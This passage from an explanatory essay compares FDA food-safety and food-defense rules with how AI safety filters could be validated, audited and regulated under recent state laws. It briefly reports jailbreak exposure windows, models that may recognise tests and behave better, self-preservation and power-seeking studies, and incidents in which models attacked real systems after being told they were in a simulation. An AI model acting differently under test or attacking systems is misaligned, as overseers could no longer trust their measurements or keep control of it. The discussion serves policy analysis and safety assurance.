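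Someone then has to act on a breach. A plant can hold a batch of beef while it works out what happened, but users read a model's answer as soon as it appears. In the safest design, the model can't answer when the filter is down. A false alarm would then cut off all users, including hospitals and companies that depend on the service, so developers have a strong reason to set the limit loosely.

The public documents don't identify who would decide. Carlucci and colleagues found a named official with the power to expand a model's deployment before an audit, but none with the power to restrict it. They caution that someone may have that power without being named in public documents. OpenAI's rule that an uncleared alert halts a process after 30 minutes comes closest, but it covers the company's own models in development, not the service customers use. Carlucci and colleagues also question whether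 30 minutes is short enough, given how much an agent can do in that time.

### When food law faces an attacker

Unlike *Salmonella*, a person who wants to poison the food supply might deliberately try to get around a control such as cooking. FDA's 2016 rule covers deliberate contamination. The rule followed incidents such as one in Japan in 2013, when a contract worker injected the pesticide malathion into frozen food. At least 2,843 people fell mildly ill, and the company recalled 6.4 million packages.

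The rule, part 121 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, looks like HACCP at first. A plant must assess, at each step, how much harm a contaminant could do, how easily someone could reach the food, and how likely an attacker would be to succeed. It must consider an attacker who works at the plant, which FDA regards as the greatest threat. At each vulnerable step, the plant adopts a protection and explains in writing how it works. It then monitors the protection, corrects failures, and verifies that staff keep it in place.

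For food defense, a plant doesn't have to validate its protections or set critical limits. FDA wrote that protections which restrict access to food "in most instances, do not lend themselves to scientific validation". A plant can measure how many bacteria die at 145°F, but it can't similarly measure how many poisoners a lock on a storage tank would stop. FDA added that a lapse in food defense is less likely to lead to contaminated food than a lapse in cooking, since on most days nobody is trying to tamper with the food. For the same reason, a plant that finds a lock open doesn't have to evaluate the food made while it was open.

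FDA first proposed requiring plants to verify that their protections were effective. It dropped that requirement from the final rule because food plants mostly verify effectiveness through validation and product testing, and the rule required neither. Plants must still verify that protections are "properly implemented" and "significantly minimizing" the vulnerability, but FDA accepts a sound written explanation and records showing consistent use. One commenter objected that protections aimed at particular steps had questionable or unproved efficacy. In response, FDA cited its own vulnerability assessments, which were expert judgments made with industry, not trials.

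In FDA's example of a failed protection, a worker who has to open a mixer often to check the product finds the lock a nuisance and keeps leaving it off. Retraining doesn't help, so the plant has to choose a different protection. An AI filter that blocks too many harmless requests puts developers under the same pressure to switch it off for some users.

An AI company could cite this rule as a precedent for skipping validation. The precedent fits some of its safeguards, such as background checks on exempt customers, which resemble FDA's locks and trusted employees. But FDA excused plants from validation because their protections were hard to test, so the precedent fits filters badly. Filters are much easier to test than locks, because a tester can attack a filter thousands of times without hurting anyone, grade every answer, and run the same attacks on a system without the filter.

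### Adaptation, new models and models that notice tests

FDA noted that terrorist groups respond to protections by turning to less protected targets. Attackers on AI systems do the same, and they can practice in private. This is the most serious objection to an equivalent validation chain for AI safeguards, because a log reduction measured in March only reflects how attackers behaved in March. Bacteria also adapt when heated slowly, but researchers could repeat the experiment with slow heating and get a new D-value that still held the next year.

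One reply is to give every result an expiry date and keep paying people to attack, as Anthropic does. A better reply is to add a limit on exposure time, which doesn't require knowing the next trick. If attackers find a new universal jailbreak every 60 days on average and the developer closes each one in six days, the service is exposed on about one day in ten. Anthropic has predicted the same kind of figure, no more than one day in every five to ten. The calculation needs discovery and repair dates for every jailbreak, including those that attackers kept to themselves, whose dates are the hardest to obtain.

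Models also change more often than ovens do, so a developer that repeated the whole validation for each update might never finish, or might stop updating. US meat plants have a milder version of this problem, because they must reassess their plans after a relevant change, such as a new recipe or different equipment. A developer could run a fixed set of attacks on the old and new versions side by side, and repeat the full human test only if the new version did worse by more than an agreed margin. If the full test were needed, fifty people working 34 hours each could supply the 1,700 hours of Anthropic's 2026 exercise in about a week, provided the developer could find fifty who were skilled enough.

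The third objection is that a model might recognize a test and behave better than it would in real use. This problem has no counterpart in food, since *Salmonella* can't recognize a test. The forecasting method would fail too, because the elicitation probability measured in the test would be too low. Jones and colleagues used their method on power-seeking and self-preservation, asking a model multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of background instructions. The forecasts were accurate, but the researchers warned that such answers might not reflect behavior on more open-ended prompts.

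This is a serious problem for safeguards that depend on the model's own conduct, including refusal training. It is a smaller problem for a separate filter that reads text and returns a score, especially if testers replay real conversations through it. For the model itself, the only solution so far is to keep measuring its behavior in actual use, where nothing would indicate that it is being tested. Anthropic's July incidents suggest the opposite mismatch can also occur, as models attacked real systems after being told that they were in a simulation.

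### What the law could specify

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. Its act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires large developers to publish a safety framework, update it every year and report before releasing a new or substantially modified model (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the act and the developer's internal controls, following generally accepted auditing standards and best practices (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York require developers only to describe how they use third parties (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

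Because the developer writes the framework, the auditor mostly checks whether the company did what it promised. If the framework contains no limit, the auditor has none to test, much as a meat plant with the wrong time and temperature limits can pass every verification check. If a standards body published a required number of attacks, the reference to best practices might lead an auditor to start applying it without any change in the law.

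The California law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), signed on September 9, gives a state agency until 2028 to set up a system for designating independent verification organizations. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, so two organizations could judge the same filter by different tests. The agency must convene working groups on standards, with safety experts and engineers from competing companies. Developers don't have to hire a designated organization. An earlier draft, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*, would have based designation on whether an applicant's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", but that test isn't in the final text.

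These are the points at which law could add requirements to the chain now:

| Link | Food | AI law and codes now | What a law could require today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable risk | Sometimes stated, as for juice | Illinois defines the harm; EU signatories set their own criteria | A written estimate, with its assumptions |
| Unit of reduction | Logs of a named pathogen | California leaves metrics to each verification organization | A common format: attacks, successes, hours and people |
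| Test attackers | Catalogued strains and paired surrogate data | No standard set | A description of who attacked, and evidence that results transfer |
| Operating conditions | Listed in the supporting study | Illinois requires a report on substantially modified models | A complete list of versions, routes and exemptions, and triggers for retesting |
| Monitored limit | A reading below the limit is a deviation | EU signatories recognize the need to assess safeguards continuously | Filters on every listed route, a time limit for stopping, and a named person who can stop the service |

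A legislature could write the last two rows as firm requirements because, without knowing how good the filter is, an inspector can check whether a route is on the list and whether a test request gets through. For the first three rows, nobody can yet confirm the numbers a law might demand, so for now a law could only require companies to document what they assumed and measured. The wording on continuous assessment in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) would need the same sort of detail before an outsider could check it.

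If a legislature accepted written explanations for AI filters, as FDA does for locks, it could require trial results instead once a standard set of attackers exists.

More laws may follow. In July 2026 DLA Piper (2026) called the Illinois act the only US AI law that requires an outside audit, but reported that two members of Congress had circulated a draft that would have the federal government license verification organizations and require large developers to hire them. Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea. Under California's law, a developer accused of causing harm can cite in court an audit that followed an identified standard, and the court must treat that as relevant but not conclusive.
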